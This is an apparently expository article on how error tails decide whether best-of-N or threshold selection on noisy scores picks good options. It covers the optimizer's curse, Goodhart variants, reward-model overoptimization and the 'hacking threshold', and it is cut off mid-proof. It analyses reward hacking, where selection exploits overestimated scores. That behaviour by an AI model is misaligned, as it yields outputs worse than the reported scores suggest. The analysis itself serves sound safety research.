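# How the tails of model error decide whether the top-scoring option is good

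## Picking the highest-scoring option when scores contain error

Many automated systems generate options, score each one and pick the highest-scoring one. For example, a language model drafts a hundred answers and a second model, the reward model, grades them. Similarly, a robot's planner compares possible movements, and a company ranks projects by forecast profit. These scores are only estimates. Some options score highly because they are good and others because they were overestimated, and picking the highest score favours both. Whether considering more options leads to a better choice depends largely on how often very large errors occur and whether they are more common among bad options than good ones.

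Suppose a robot has to push a block to a marked spot. Its planner samples a thousand action sequences, and a world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions, predicts the outcome of each. The robot then carries out the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that this method can exploit the model's errors, because sequences whose returns are overestimated rise to the top of the ranking.

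Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how good the top-scored candidates are by executing every candidate from two publicly available world models in simulation. For one of the models, on a maze task with a small search, the 64 final candidates included at least one success in 90.3% of 144 episodes. The top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% and a randomly chosen one in 34.0%, so choosing by score beat choosing at random but still missed many available successes. After a much larger search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random one in 76.9%. The larger search had already filtered the candidates many times with the same score, and Zhang and Li argue that the remaining differences between them were the ones the score was least able to detect.

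### Notation and two models of selection

Let V be the true value of an option, U its score, and X the error, meaning the score minus the true value. Then

U = V + X.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same letters. The equation by itself assumes nothing, since X is simply whatever is left over. The substance lies in what one assumes about the distribution of X and its relation to V. (Where a model predicts a cost or a distance, as the robot's planner does, one flips the sign so that higher is better.)

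One of the two standard ways to model the choice is best-of-N selection, in which the optimizer draws N options independently from some source, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this procedure in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, where the source is a language model and each option is a response to a prompt. The selected value is the expected true value of the returned option.

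In threshold selection, the optimizer accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold t and returns one of them at random. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this rule for a regulator who permits only system states that score well enough on a metric. Kwa and colleagues note that it could also describe an agent that takes a random acceptable action. The rule appeals to theorists because the expected value of the selected option is a single conditional expectation, E[V | U > t], which is much easier to handle than a maximum.

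The two rules tend to select nearly the same options if the threshold admits the top 1/N of scores. Each score has a quantile u, the fraction of all options that score lower. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the density of the best-of-N winner's quantile as N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. The mean of that density is N/(N+1), which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses as its theoretical curve for the quality of best-of-N. A random member of the top 1/N has an average quantile of 1 − 1/(2N). With N = 1,000, the average quantile is about 0.999 for the best-of-N winner and 0.9995 for the threshold pick.

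The highest-scoring of N options falls in the top 1/N of scores with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N, and in the top 5/N more than 99% of the time. Threshold selection at the same N is therefore slightly stricter than picking the highest scorer. If the average true value of options approaches a limit as their score quantile approaches 1, the average true value under both rules approaches that limit as N grows. Limit theorems for one rule therefore mostly carry over to the other, although exact figures at N = 50 do not.

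### An overestimated winner can still be a better winner

Picking the highest-scoring option when scores contain error can cause two problems, which people often conflate. The winner is nearly always worse than its score indicates, but this is often harmless. The serious problem is that the winner can be worse than it would have been with fewer options to choose from, which happens only under particular conditions.

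Smith and Winkler (2006) proved a result in decision analysis, in *The optimizer's curse*, that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. To see why, suppose the errors average zero for each option, and let B be the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as B's score, which averages B's true value. B's true value is in turn at least as high as the winner's. So the winner's score is on average at least its true value, and strictly higher if noise can change the pick. This holds for any error distribution with mean zero. An estimator that is pessimistic on average can offset the effect, so the winner is usually but not always overestimated.

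Smith and Winkler's illustration, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are each worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With a thousand such options, the highest estimate would average 3.24. The disappointment grows with the number of options, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the only loss from comparing more options is the effort.

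If the options instead differ in true value, with V following a standard Gaussian distribution and the error distributed as before, an option's true value is on average exactly half its score. The top-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For 100 options the figures are 3.55 and 1.77, and for 1,000 they are 4.58 and 2.29. Between 10 options and 1,000, the overestimate and the true value both more than double, so a growing gap between score and true value does not by itself show that the search has gone too far.

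The gap can also open because true value falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. In the pattern they describe, the true reward first rises with N, then declines while the score keeps climbing. They call the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold. The average winning score rises with N both here and in the Gaussian case, so telling the two apart requires either measurements of V or some knowledge of the errors, especially how quickly large errors become rare.

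### Light and heavy tails

The tail function of a random variable X is Pr(X > x), the probability that X exceeds x. Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Because t can be arbitrarily small, this means the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. X is light-tailed if the product stays bounded for at least one positive t. Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed, as is any distribution with an upper limit. Power laws are heavy-tailed, as is the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. Some writers use "heavy-tailed" only for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the log-normal.

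The tail of the error distribution determines how likely a large error is to be larger still by a fixed amount. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a Gaussian draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, a draw of at least 4 has a 37% chance of being at least 5, and a draw of at least 100 has the same chance of being at least 101. For a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with tail index 3 and minimum 1, where Pr(X > x) = x^(−3), the chance rises from 51% for going from 4 to 5 to 97% for going from 100 to 101.

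Most theorems about heavy tails need slightly more regularity than the bare definition provides. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The ratio approaches 2 because either the first draw or the second can be huge, while the chance that two moderately large draws add up to a large sum becomes negligible. At x = 100, the ratio for the Pareto distribution above is about 2.1. For a standard Gaussian, the ratio at x = 6 is about 11,000, because two draws of 3 are far more likely than a single draw of 6. A score is also a sum, of the value V and the error X. When both have Gaussian tails, a very high score typically comes from a fairly high value plus a fairly high error. When both are heavy-tailed, one of them supplies nearly all of the score.

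"Subexponential" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the literature on Goodhart effects, it refers to heavy-tailed distributions. In another branch of statistics, it refers to distributions whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential, which include the Gaussian but not the Pareto.

### How fast the largest error grows

The level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N is a rough estimate of the largest of N draws. The largest draw exceeds that level about 63% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before.

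| Distribution | Tail | Exceeded once in 1,000 draws | Exceeded once in 1,000,000 draws | Extreme-value limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | light | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Weibull |
| Standard Gaussian | light | 3.1 | 4.75 | Gumbel |
| Exponential, mean 1 | light | 6.9 | 13.8 | Gumbel |
| Standard log-normal | heavy | 22 | 116 | Gumbel |
| Pareto, tail index 3, minimum 1 | heavy | 10 | 100 | Fréchet |

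A thousand times more draws raises the Gaussian level by about half, doubles the exponential level and multiplies the Pareto level by ten. The Gaussian level grows roughly like √(2 ln N), the exponential level is ln N, and the Pareto level is N^(1/a) for tail index a. The Pareto distribution in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, so an optimizer that draws a million such errors should encounter one that is more than 110 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a little under 5 for Gaussian errors.

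The log-normal levels exceed the Pareto levels in both columns, even though the Pareto has the heavier tail. The order reverses further out. At one draw in a billion, the log-normal level is about 400 and the Pareto level is 1,000. Comparing tails at a single N can therefore mislead, because the class of a tail describes its behavior only as N grows very large, and a realistic N may be much smaller.

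Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of N draws behaves as N grows. We subtract a suitable centre from that maximum and divide by a suitable scale, both of which may depend on N. If the result converges to a fixed distribution that is not a single point, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet limit covers power-law tails, the Weibull limit covers distributions with a finite maximum that their tails approach as a power law, such as the uniform and the beta, and the Gumbel limit covers a broad range between them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this theorem to reward-model scores.

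Errors can be heavy-tailed even when the largest ones look Gumbel-distributed. The log-normal, for example, is heavy-tailed and has the Gumbel limit. Yano and colleagues pair the Gumbel limit with light tails and the Fréchet limit with heavy ones, which works for their examples but does not hold in general.

The three limits also differ in how predictable the maximum is. The spread of the largest of N Gaussian draws shrinks like 1/√(2 ln N), so the maximum becomes more predictable as N increases. For exponential draws the spread stays the same, and for Pareto draws it grows as fast as the maximum, so the largest errors in two searches of equal size can differ by a factor of several.

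### Why average accuracy says little about the winner

A model with a smaller average error does not always pick better options. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested this on simulated robot tasks. They executed 128 candidate plans from each starting state, so they knew the true outcome of every plan, and then trained the models further. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, by up to 23%, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. In one combination, on a task with a cube, the error fell by 23% and the quality of the chosen plans did not change. The extra training changed 80% of the picks there, but only 13% got better and 16% got worse.

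Part of the explanation is that an error shared by all the options doesn't change their ranking. If every score rises by 5, the same option wins. Lu and colleagues found that such a constant made up between 35% and 83% of the variance of the models' error in predicted cost, so training could remove a lot of error without changing the ranking. They also found that adding candidates soon stopped helping when the choice was based on the model's predictions, but kept helping when it was based on the true outcomes. They attribute this to near-ties at the top, which become more numerous as candidates are added. Among L near-tied options with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the winner's error grows like σ√(2 ln L), the Gaussian growth rate from the table.

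An LLM judge can be accurate on average but still fail to identify the best response to a particular prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses to one prompt, the best of which has quality 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top mark, the pick is random and its expected quality is about 0.74. Measuring the judge's agreement with reference labels across many prompts would not reveal this failure.

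The more general problem is that the winner often comes from the very top of the score range, which common measures of a reward model barely test. With N = 64 responses, the winner is in the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. With N = 256, the probability is about 92%. Measures such as how often the model orders a pair of responses correctly average over the whole range of scores, and only about 2% of random pairs include even one response from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual metrics, which they say average over scores that are never selected.

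Suppose a model scores 99% of options perfectly, and their true values follow a standard Gaussian. The other 1% have a true value of −5, but the model gives them a score of 10. It still orders at least 98% of random pairs correctly, which would be outstanding for a real reward model, and a test on a few hundred random pairs would turn up only a handful of mistakes. A random option is worth −0.05 on average. The highest-scoring of 10 options is worth 0.91 on average, so selection helps. But the highest-scoring of 64 is worth about −1.1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth −5, because a sample that large almost certainly includes at least one wrongly scored option.

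### Independent error and the two Goodhart effects

In that example, the faulty options' errors are associated with low true value. The simplest theory rules this out by assuming that the error X is independent of the true value V, so X has the same distribution whatever V is. This is stronger than requiring the error to average zero at each true value, because the spread and tails of the error must also be the same at every true value.

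When error is independent of true value, selecting by score does at least as well on average as picking at random. An option of true value v passes a threshold t with probability Pr(X > t − v), where X is the error, and this probability never falls as v rises. Better options therefore pass at least as often as worse ones, so the average value of the options that pass is at least the average of all options. The same holds for best-of-N, because a higher score always gives an option a better chance of winning. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes this result as an exercise, followed by a second exercise to find an example where the error is unbiased but not independent and selection does worse than chance.

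Whether the error is independent of the true value V depends on the scale used for the scores. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so if each positive score is replaced with its logarithm, large errors look much smaller but the same option is chosen, and the choice is no better. The new error, log U − V, generally varies with V, so theorems about independent error no longer apply to it. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to be violated in practice, and they need it only for some of their results.

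Manheim and Garrabrant name two ways in which selecting on a score goes wrong. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual options for which the ordinary relation between score and value no longer holds. Smith and Winkler's three worthless options show only the regressional effect, and the model with a fault on 1% of its options is a crude example of the extremal one.

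## Light-tailed error that is independent of true value

When error is independent of true value, how much better the top-scoring option is than a random pick depends mainly on the tail of the error. This gain can be worked out exactly when the true value V and the error X are both Gaussian.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero. If an option has score u and true value v, its error must be u − v, so the density of V given the score is proportional to

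exp(−v² / 2var(V)) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2var(X)).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so V given the score is again Gaussian, and its mean is at the peak of the quadratic. Setting the derivative to zero gives v/var(V) = (u − v)/var(X), and therefore

E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this formula that allows nonzero means, and Kwa and colleagues call it the "Regressional Goodhart Identity". It also holds approximately when V is Gaussian and the error has some other distribution on a sufficiently narrow range. Gao and colleagues interpret it to mean that selection pressure goes partly into value and partly into noise, in proportion to their variances.

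The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means a higher expected value. With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example where the best of 1,000 options was worth 2.29 on average. The best of 1,000,000 has an average score of 6.88 and an average true value of 3.44, so the average overestimate again equals the average true value.

A noisier score makes the gains smaller. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, a fifth of the winning score is value, and the top-scoring of 1,000 options is worth 1.45 on average. Reaching 2.29 then takes nearly four million options. In general, the winner's expected value is the standard deviation of V, times the correlation between score and value, times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws.

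Some recent measurements on language models fit this picture. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true values and trained much smaller reward models on its pairwise preferences. They then selected responses with the small models and measured the gain in true value. In their formula, the gain is proportional to the square root of either the logarithm of the number of training comparisons or a measure of selection strength (roughly ln N for best-of-N), whichever is smaller. They derived the formula from the problem of choosing among independent Gaussian values using noisy comparisons, and it fitted their results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

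However, a good fit to the growth rate is weak evidence about the errors themselves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward eventually fell as the score kept rising, which the Gaussian formula rules out. They concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect was occurring.

### Value can grow without limit

Selected value also keeps growing under many other errors. Kwa and colleagues prove the following theorem for threshold selection. Let X and V be independent, let V have a finite mean and no upper limit, and suppose that

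Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] → ∞.

The condition requires that, among errors above t, the share that also exceed t + 1 approaches zero as t grows. For a standard Gaussian, this share is about 1 in 40,000 at t = 10. For an exponential distribution, the share is the same at every t, so the theorem does not apply.

To prove it, we pick any level c and show that the selected value eventually exceeds c. We call an option low if V < c, high if V > c + 1, and middling otherwise.

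A low option passes the threshold only if its error exceeds t − c, so it passes with probability at most Pr(X > t − c). A high option passes whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1, so it passes with probability at least Pr(X > t − c − 1). Let p be the share of high options before selection, which is positive because V has no upper limit. After selection, the ratio of low options to high ones is at most

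(1/p) · Pr(X > t − c) / Pr(X > t − c − 1),

and by assumption this goes to zero.

That is not quite enough, because a few low options could be so bad that they drag the average down. Let q be the average value of low options before selection. Selection cannot reduce this average, because the error is independent of true value. If a, m and b are the shares of low, middling and high options after selection, the selected value is at least

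a·q + m·c + b·(c + 1) = c + b − a·(c − q).

This exceeds c once a/b is below 1/(c − q), which happens when t is large enough. Since c was arbitrary, the selected value grows without limit.

The theorem also applies to best-of-N selection. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random option from those that score higher, so best-of-N is equivalent to threshold selection at that score. As N grows, the runner-up's score rises past any fixed level, so the value of the selected option grows without limit.

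Kwa and colleagues also tested best-of-N on synthetic data, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian error, the selected value rose steadily with N. If V is also Gaussian, the selected value should reach about 7.7 at the largest N, according to the formula above.

### What the tail condition rules out

Light tails in both the true value V and the error X do not guarantee that the expected true value grows without limit as the score rises. Suppose V is exponential with rate 2, so that its mean is 0.5, and X is exponential with rate 1. Given a score u, the density of V is proportional to e^(−2v) · e^(−(u−v)), which is proportional to e^(−v) for v between 0 and u. The mean of V therefore approaches 1 as u grows. Selecting for high scores can at most double the average true value, even though V has no upper limit.

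The condition also excludes errors whose tails fall in large jumps. An earlier presentation of the proof, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), points out that any constant step can replace the 1 in the condition, but the selected value may have no limit if the tail falls in very large jumps. For example, let V be a standard Gaussian and let X take only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where 2^k has probability proportional to exp(−4^k/8). The tail of X falls faster than any exponential.

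For large k, the most likely way to pass a threshold of 1.85·2^k is with an error of 2^k and a true value of at least 0.85·2^k. At a threshold of 1.95·2^k, an error of 2^(k+1) and an ordinary true value are more likely. As the threshold rises, the true value of the selected option therefore climbs to ever higher peaks and drops back to about zero after each one. Real scoring errors are unlikely to look like this, but the example shows why the theorem constrains the ratio of the tail at t + 1 to the tail at t, and not just how fast the tail shrinks overall.

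If the error never exceeds B, an option that scores above a threshold t must have a true value above t − B, so raising the threshold raises the minimum true value.

### The correlation disappears while value rises

One test of a score is whether it still correlates with true value among the options it selects. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that, in the Gaussian case, the correlation within the top-scoring fraction α of options goes to zero as α does. It shrinks roughly like 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the value.

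The table gives exact figures for the case where both variances are 1.

| Options kept | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and value among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls because the kept scores bunch together. Above a high threshold t, Gaussian scores have a standard deviation of roughly var(U)/t, which shrinks as t rises. The variance of V at a given score stays the same, at 0.5 here, whether the score is 1 or 7. Score differences within the slice eventually become too small to help much in identifying the better option, even though the slice as a whole is better than the options below it.

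The correlation declines slowly, particularly for an accurate score. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the value's, the correlation is still about 0.7 among the top 1 in 5 × 10²¹ options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination "benign" because expected true value goes to its maximum, which is infinite for a Gaussian, even though the correlation goes to zero. In a "weak" Goodhart effect, expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum. A vanishing correlation among the finalists is compatible with both, so anyone monitoring a selection process can distinguish them only by comparing the average true value of successive slices.

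Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of earlier results is too broad in putting all pairs of independent, light-tailed value and error in the benign class. In the example with two exponential distributions, both tails are light, but the selected value levels off at 1, which makes the effect weak by their definition.

### The price of explaining a score by error

The difference between Gaussian and exponential error comes down to how quickly the error's density falls. Gui and colleagues define the hazard slope of an error with density p as

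ψ(x) = −d/dx ln p(x).

The log density of a mean-zero Gaussian error falls at a rate of x/var(X), which grows with x. For an exponential error with rate λ, it falls at a rate of λ at every positive x. For a Pareto error with tail index a, it falls at a rate of (a + 1)/x, which shrinks towards zero as x grows.

Suppose an option has a very high score s. Perhaps its true value is ordinary and the error is huge, or perhaps its true value is one unit higher and the error is one unit smaller. The second explanation needs less error, which makes it more probable by a factor of about e^ψ(s), before one accounts for how common the two true values are. The hazard slope is thus the price, in units of log-likelihood, of attributing one more unit of the score to error. More precisely, the observed score multiplies the original probability of each true value v by a weight proportional to

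p(s − v) / p(s) = exp(∫ ψ(x) dx), with the integral running from s − v to s.

Suppose value and error both have smooth, single-peaked densities whose logarithms never get less steep farther from the peak. The most likely split of a high score into value and error is then the one where both log-densities fall at the same rate. Otherwise, moving a little of the score from the steeper side to the shallower one would give a more probable split. For two Gaussians, this means v/var(V) = x/var(X), so the score is again divided in proportion to the variances. If V is instead exponential with rate 1 and the error is a standard Gaussian, the slopes match when the error is 1. The typical overestimate then stays near 1 however high the score goes, so further increases in the score are increases in value.

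### Three outcomes when value has a maximum

True value often has a maximum. A program passes all its tests or it doesn't, and a maths answer cannot be more than correct. Gui and colleagues analyse this case. They assume that V lies in a bounded range, that the error is independent of V with a positive and reasonably smooth density, and that the hazard slope has a limit, possibly infinite, as the error grows. They also assume that options arbitrarily close to the maximum value occur with positive probability. The limit of the slope then determines the expected true value at very high scores, and with it the limit of best-of-N selection:

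- If the slope grows without limit, expected value approaches the maximum.
- If the slope approaches a positive constant λ, expected value approaches a plateau between the average and the maximum.
- If the slope vanishes, expected value returns to the average of all options, as it does for heavy-tailed errors such as the Pareto.

The height of the plateau is

m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

This is the average of V with the probability of each value v reweighted by e^(λv), which is called exponential tilting. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary average. It rises with λ, because its derivative is the variance of V under the new weights, and it approaches the maximum of V as λ goes to infinity.

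**Proof for a constant limit.** Let L be the largest absolute value that V can take. If the score is s, the error must lie between s − L and s + L. For any η > 0, once s is large enough, the hazard slope is within η of λ throughout this interval. The integral in the weight for value v therefore differs from λv by at most Lη. Since η can be as small as we like, the weights converge to e^(λv), uniformly over all possible values. Because V is bounded, the weighted average then converges to m(λ).

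**Proof for a growing slope.** For any small δ, let the lower group be the options at least δ below the maximum, and the upper group those within δ/2 of it. To reach the same score s, an option in the lower group needs at least δ/2 more error than one in the upper group. If the slope is at least K throughout the relevant range, this extra error makes the lower option's error density smaller by a factor of at least e^(Kδ/2), which goes to infinity with s because K does. The upper group contains a positive share of all options, so the lower group's probability goes to zero as s increases, and expected value ends up no more than δ below the maximum. Since δ was arbitrary, expected value tends to the maximum.

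The second argument closely resembles the proof of Kwa and colleagues' theorem. In both, a worse option needs more error to reach the same score, and the relative probability of that extra error goes to zero. A growing hazard slope implies their tail condition because it makes the density at t + 1 negligible relative to the density at t as t grows.

### Good or bad, with even odds

In the simplest bounded case, the true value V is 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one, with equal probability. An option with score s has error s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. The log-odds that it is good, log[P(V = 1 | s) / P(V = 0 | s)], are then the integral of the hazard slope from s − 1 to s.

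For Gaussian error with variance 1, the slope at x is x, so the log-odds are

s²/2 − (s − 1)²/2 = s − 1/2.

The chance that the option is good rises from 50% at a score of 0.5 to 82% at 2, 92% at 3 and 99% at 5. To score 5, a bad option needs an error of 5, while a good one needs an error of only 4, which is 90 times as likely.

Now suppose the error follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|). The log-density falls with slope 1 for every positive error, so adding 1 to the error makes it e times less likely, whether it goes from 4 to 5 or from 499 to 500. At any score above 1, the log-odds are therefore 1, and the chance that the option is good is e/(1 + e), or 73%. About a third of all options score above 1, and picking the highest of them is no better than picking one at random, because above 1 a higher score doesn't make an option more likely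 to be good.

A Laplace distribution with scale 1 has variance 2, so the comparison slightly favours the Gaussian. Reducing the variance to 1 raises the slope to √2 and the plateau to 80%, but the two cases still differ in kind.

| Error | Hazard slope at a large error x | Limit of selected value | Limit when V is 0 or 1 with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | x | maximum | 1 |
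| Density falling like e^(−x^1.5) | 1.5√x | maximum | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | plateau | 0.73 |
| Logistic, scale 1 | approaches 1 | plateau | 0.73 |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 4/x | average | 0.5 |

The second row shows that selection can still reach the maximum when the error's tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's, as long as its slope keeps growing.

### How high the plateau is

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out a plateau for true values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with rate λ. Such an error is always positive, but the shared part of it does not affect the ranking. At any score above 1, the density of V is proportional to e^(λv) on the interval from 0 to 1, and integrating gives an expected value of

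(λe^λ − e^λ + 1) / (λ(e^λ − 1)).

The plateau is 0.58 for λ = 1, 0.81 for λ = 5 and 0.90 for λ = 10, compared with an average of 0.5 without selection. The average error is 1/λ, so when the score is accurate, the plateau is below the maximum by about the average error.

The plateau begins exactly at a score of 1, and the share of options above it is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. With λ = 10, this is the top tenth. Within that slice, the correlation between score and value is exactly zero, because the exponential distribution has no memory: once an option has passed the threshold, the amount by which it exceeds it has the same distribution whatever the option's true value. A buyer who has narrowed the field to the top tenth might as well draw lots. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang also express the plateau in terms of the noise-to-signal ratio ε, but their conversion takes the variance of the uniform value to be 1 when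 it is 1/12. The correct relation is λ = √12/ε.)

Gui and colleagues checked the predictions in simulations with V uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, budgets of up to 512 options and six levels of correlation between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95. With Gaussian error, selected value kept rising up to 512 options at every correlation. With Laplace error, they found no statistically supported decline at any correlation. Their formula gives a Laplace plateau of about 0.72 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.50 at 0.95, so selected value gets much closer to the maximum of 1.73 when the score is more accurate, but does not reach it.

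In principle, one can tell which case applies without knowing the formula for the error. The limiting hazard slope is the rate at which the logarithm of Pr(X > x) eventually falls, so Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the share of incorrect responses that score above each level on a logarithmic scale. A curve that keeps getting steeper points to a growing hazard slope, a straight line to a plateau, and a flattening curve to a heavy tail. But the theorems concern the far end of this curve, where any real sample has few points or none.

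### When value rises at every score

These limits do not determine how expected value behaves at finite scores. It could fall over some range of scores and recover later, and an optimizer with a realistic number of options might never reach the scores where it recovers. Ruling this out requires a condition on the whole error density, not only on its tail.

The two-value case shows what the condition has to be. Let V be either a or b, with a < b. As the score s rises, the log-odds in favour of b change at the rate

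ψ(s − a) − ψ(s − b).

The first term is the slope at the larger error, which the worse option must have to reach the same score, and the second is the slope at the smaller error. Expected value falls wherever the slope is lower at the larger error, because a higher score then makes the worse option more likely. To rule this out for every a, b and s, the hazard slope must never decrease. This is equivalent to the density being log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. The Gaussian, exponential, Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions are all log-concave.

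Gui and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. If the error density is log-concave, expected true value never falls as the score rises, for any distribution of V on a bounded interval. If it is not log-concave, there is some two-valued V for which expected value falls somewhere. The first half follows from the identity

d/ds E[V | U = s] = −Cov(V, ψ(s − V) | U = s),

which holds when the hazard slope is continuous. At a fixed score, a higher V means a smaller error, and so a slope that is no higher. The covariance is then zero or negative, and expected value cannot fall. For Gaussian error, the right-hand side is the variance of V given the score, divided by var(X). Expected value therefore rises at every score that leaves any doubt about V. The conclusion also survives any increasing change of the scale on which one measures value, and it extends to best-of-N: with log-concave independent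 error, adding options never reduces the selected value.

A mixture of accurate and inaccurate scores can produce errors that are light-tailed but not log-concave. Suppose again that V is 0 or 1 with even odds. The model's error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on 99% of options and 2 on the other 1%, and whether an option falls in that 1% is independent of its true value. The hazard slope rises at first, drops where the inaccurate scores take over, and then rises again without limit. By the theorem, the expected true value approaches 1 as the score increases.

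A threshold of 1 keeps about the top quarter of options, and 99.4% of those are good. A threshold of 3 keeps about 1 in 890, nearly all of them from the inaccurate 1%, and only 70% are good. The threshold has to rise to 10 before 92% are good, and only about one option in 54 million scores above 10.

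## Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value

The hazard slope of a heavy-tailed error such as the Pareto falls towards zero as the error grows. To score 100, a worthless option needs an error of 100 and an option worth 1 needs an error of 99, and under such a distribution the two errors are almost equally likely. Very high scores therefore carry almost no information about true value, and the winner's expected true value can fall back to that of a random option as the search grows. It cannot fall below that level while the error is independent of true value, but stopping the search earlier would usually have given a much better expected result.

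### One large part instead of two medium ones

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the effect with a contour plot. Each possible option is a point, with its true value V on one axis and its error X on the other, and contour lines join points of equal probability density. All the points with the same score s lie on the line V + X = s. The most likely combination of true value and error for that score is the point where the line meets the contour of highest density.

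For two Gaussians with equal variances, the contours of their joint density are circles, and the line of constant score touches the highest one at its midpoint. A very high score is therefore typically half value and half error. For two heavy-tailed distributions, the contours bend inwards between the axes, like the sides of a four-pointed star. The line meets the highest contours near its two ends, where either value or error makes up almost the whole score and the other is ordinary. Exponential tails with equal rates are the boundary case, where the contours run parallel to the line and every split is equally likely.

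The contours bend inwards because the log-density of a heavy-tailed distribution gets flatter further out. If we move one unit from the smaller part of a score to the larger part, the smaller part's log-density rises by more than the larger part's falls, so the less even split is more likely.

If two independent draws from a Pareto distribution with tail index 3 and minimum 1 add up to 100, a split of 1 and 99 is about 400,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. Among pairs that add up to more than 100, both draws exceed 10 only about 0.2% of the time.

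The essay notes that when value and error have the same heavy tail, a very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, nearly all very high scores come from error, and the options with those scores are about as good on average as options picked at random. In the essay's worked example, mild selection raises expected value, but stronger selection lowers it because error makes up more and more of the score.

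### When expected value returns to the average

Kwa and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem about threshold selection. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that

- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, and
- for some p > 1, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because, in the limit, selecting on the score does no better than not selecting at all.

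Power laws, the log-normal, and tails that fall like e^(−x^c) with c between 0 and 1 all meet the second condition. The third condition requires the tail of value to be lighter than the tail of error by more than a factor of t. This holds whenever value is light-tailed and error is heavy-tailed, because an exponentially small tail divided by a heavier-than-exponential one shrinks faster than any power of t. It also holds whenever value has a maximum. The third condition therefore matters only when value is also heavy-tailed.

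The conclusion carries over to best-of-N by the same argument about the runner-up's score as for light-tailed error.

### The proof, region by region

Like Kwa and colleagues, we assume for convenience that V has a density f. (They suspect that the theorem does not need it.) An option of true value v passes the threshold with probability Pr(X > t − v). Let

Q(v) = Pr(X > t − v) / Pr(X > t),

which compares its chance of passing with that of an option of value zero. Then

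E[V | U > t] = ∫ v·f(v)·Q(v) dv / ∫ f(v)·Q(v) dv.

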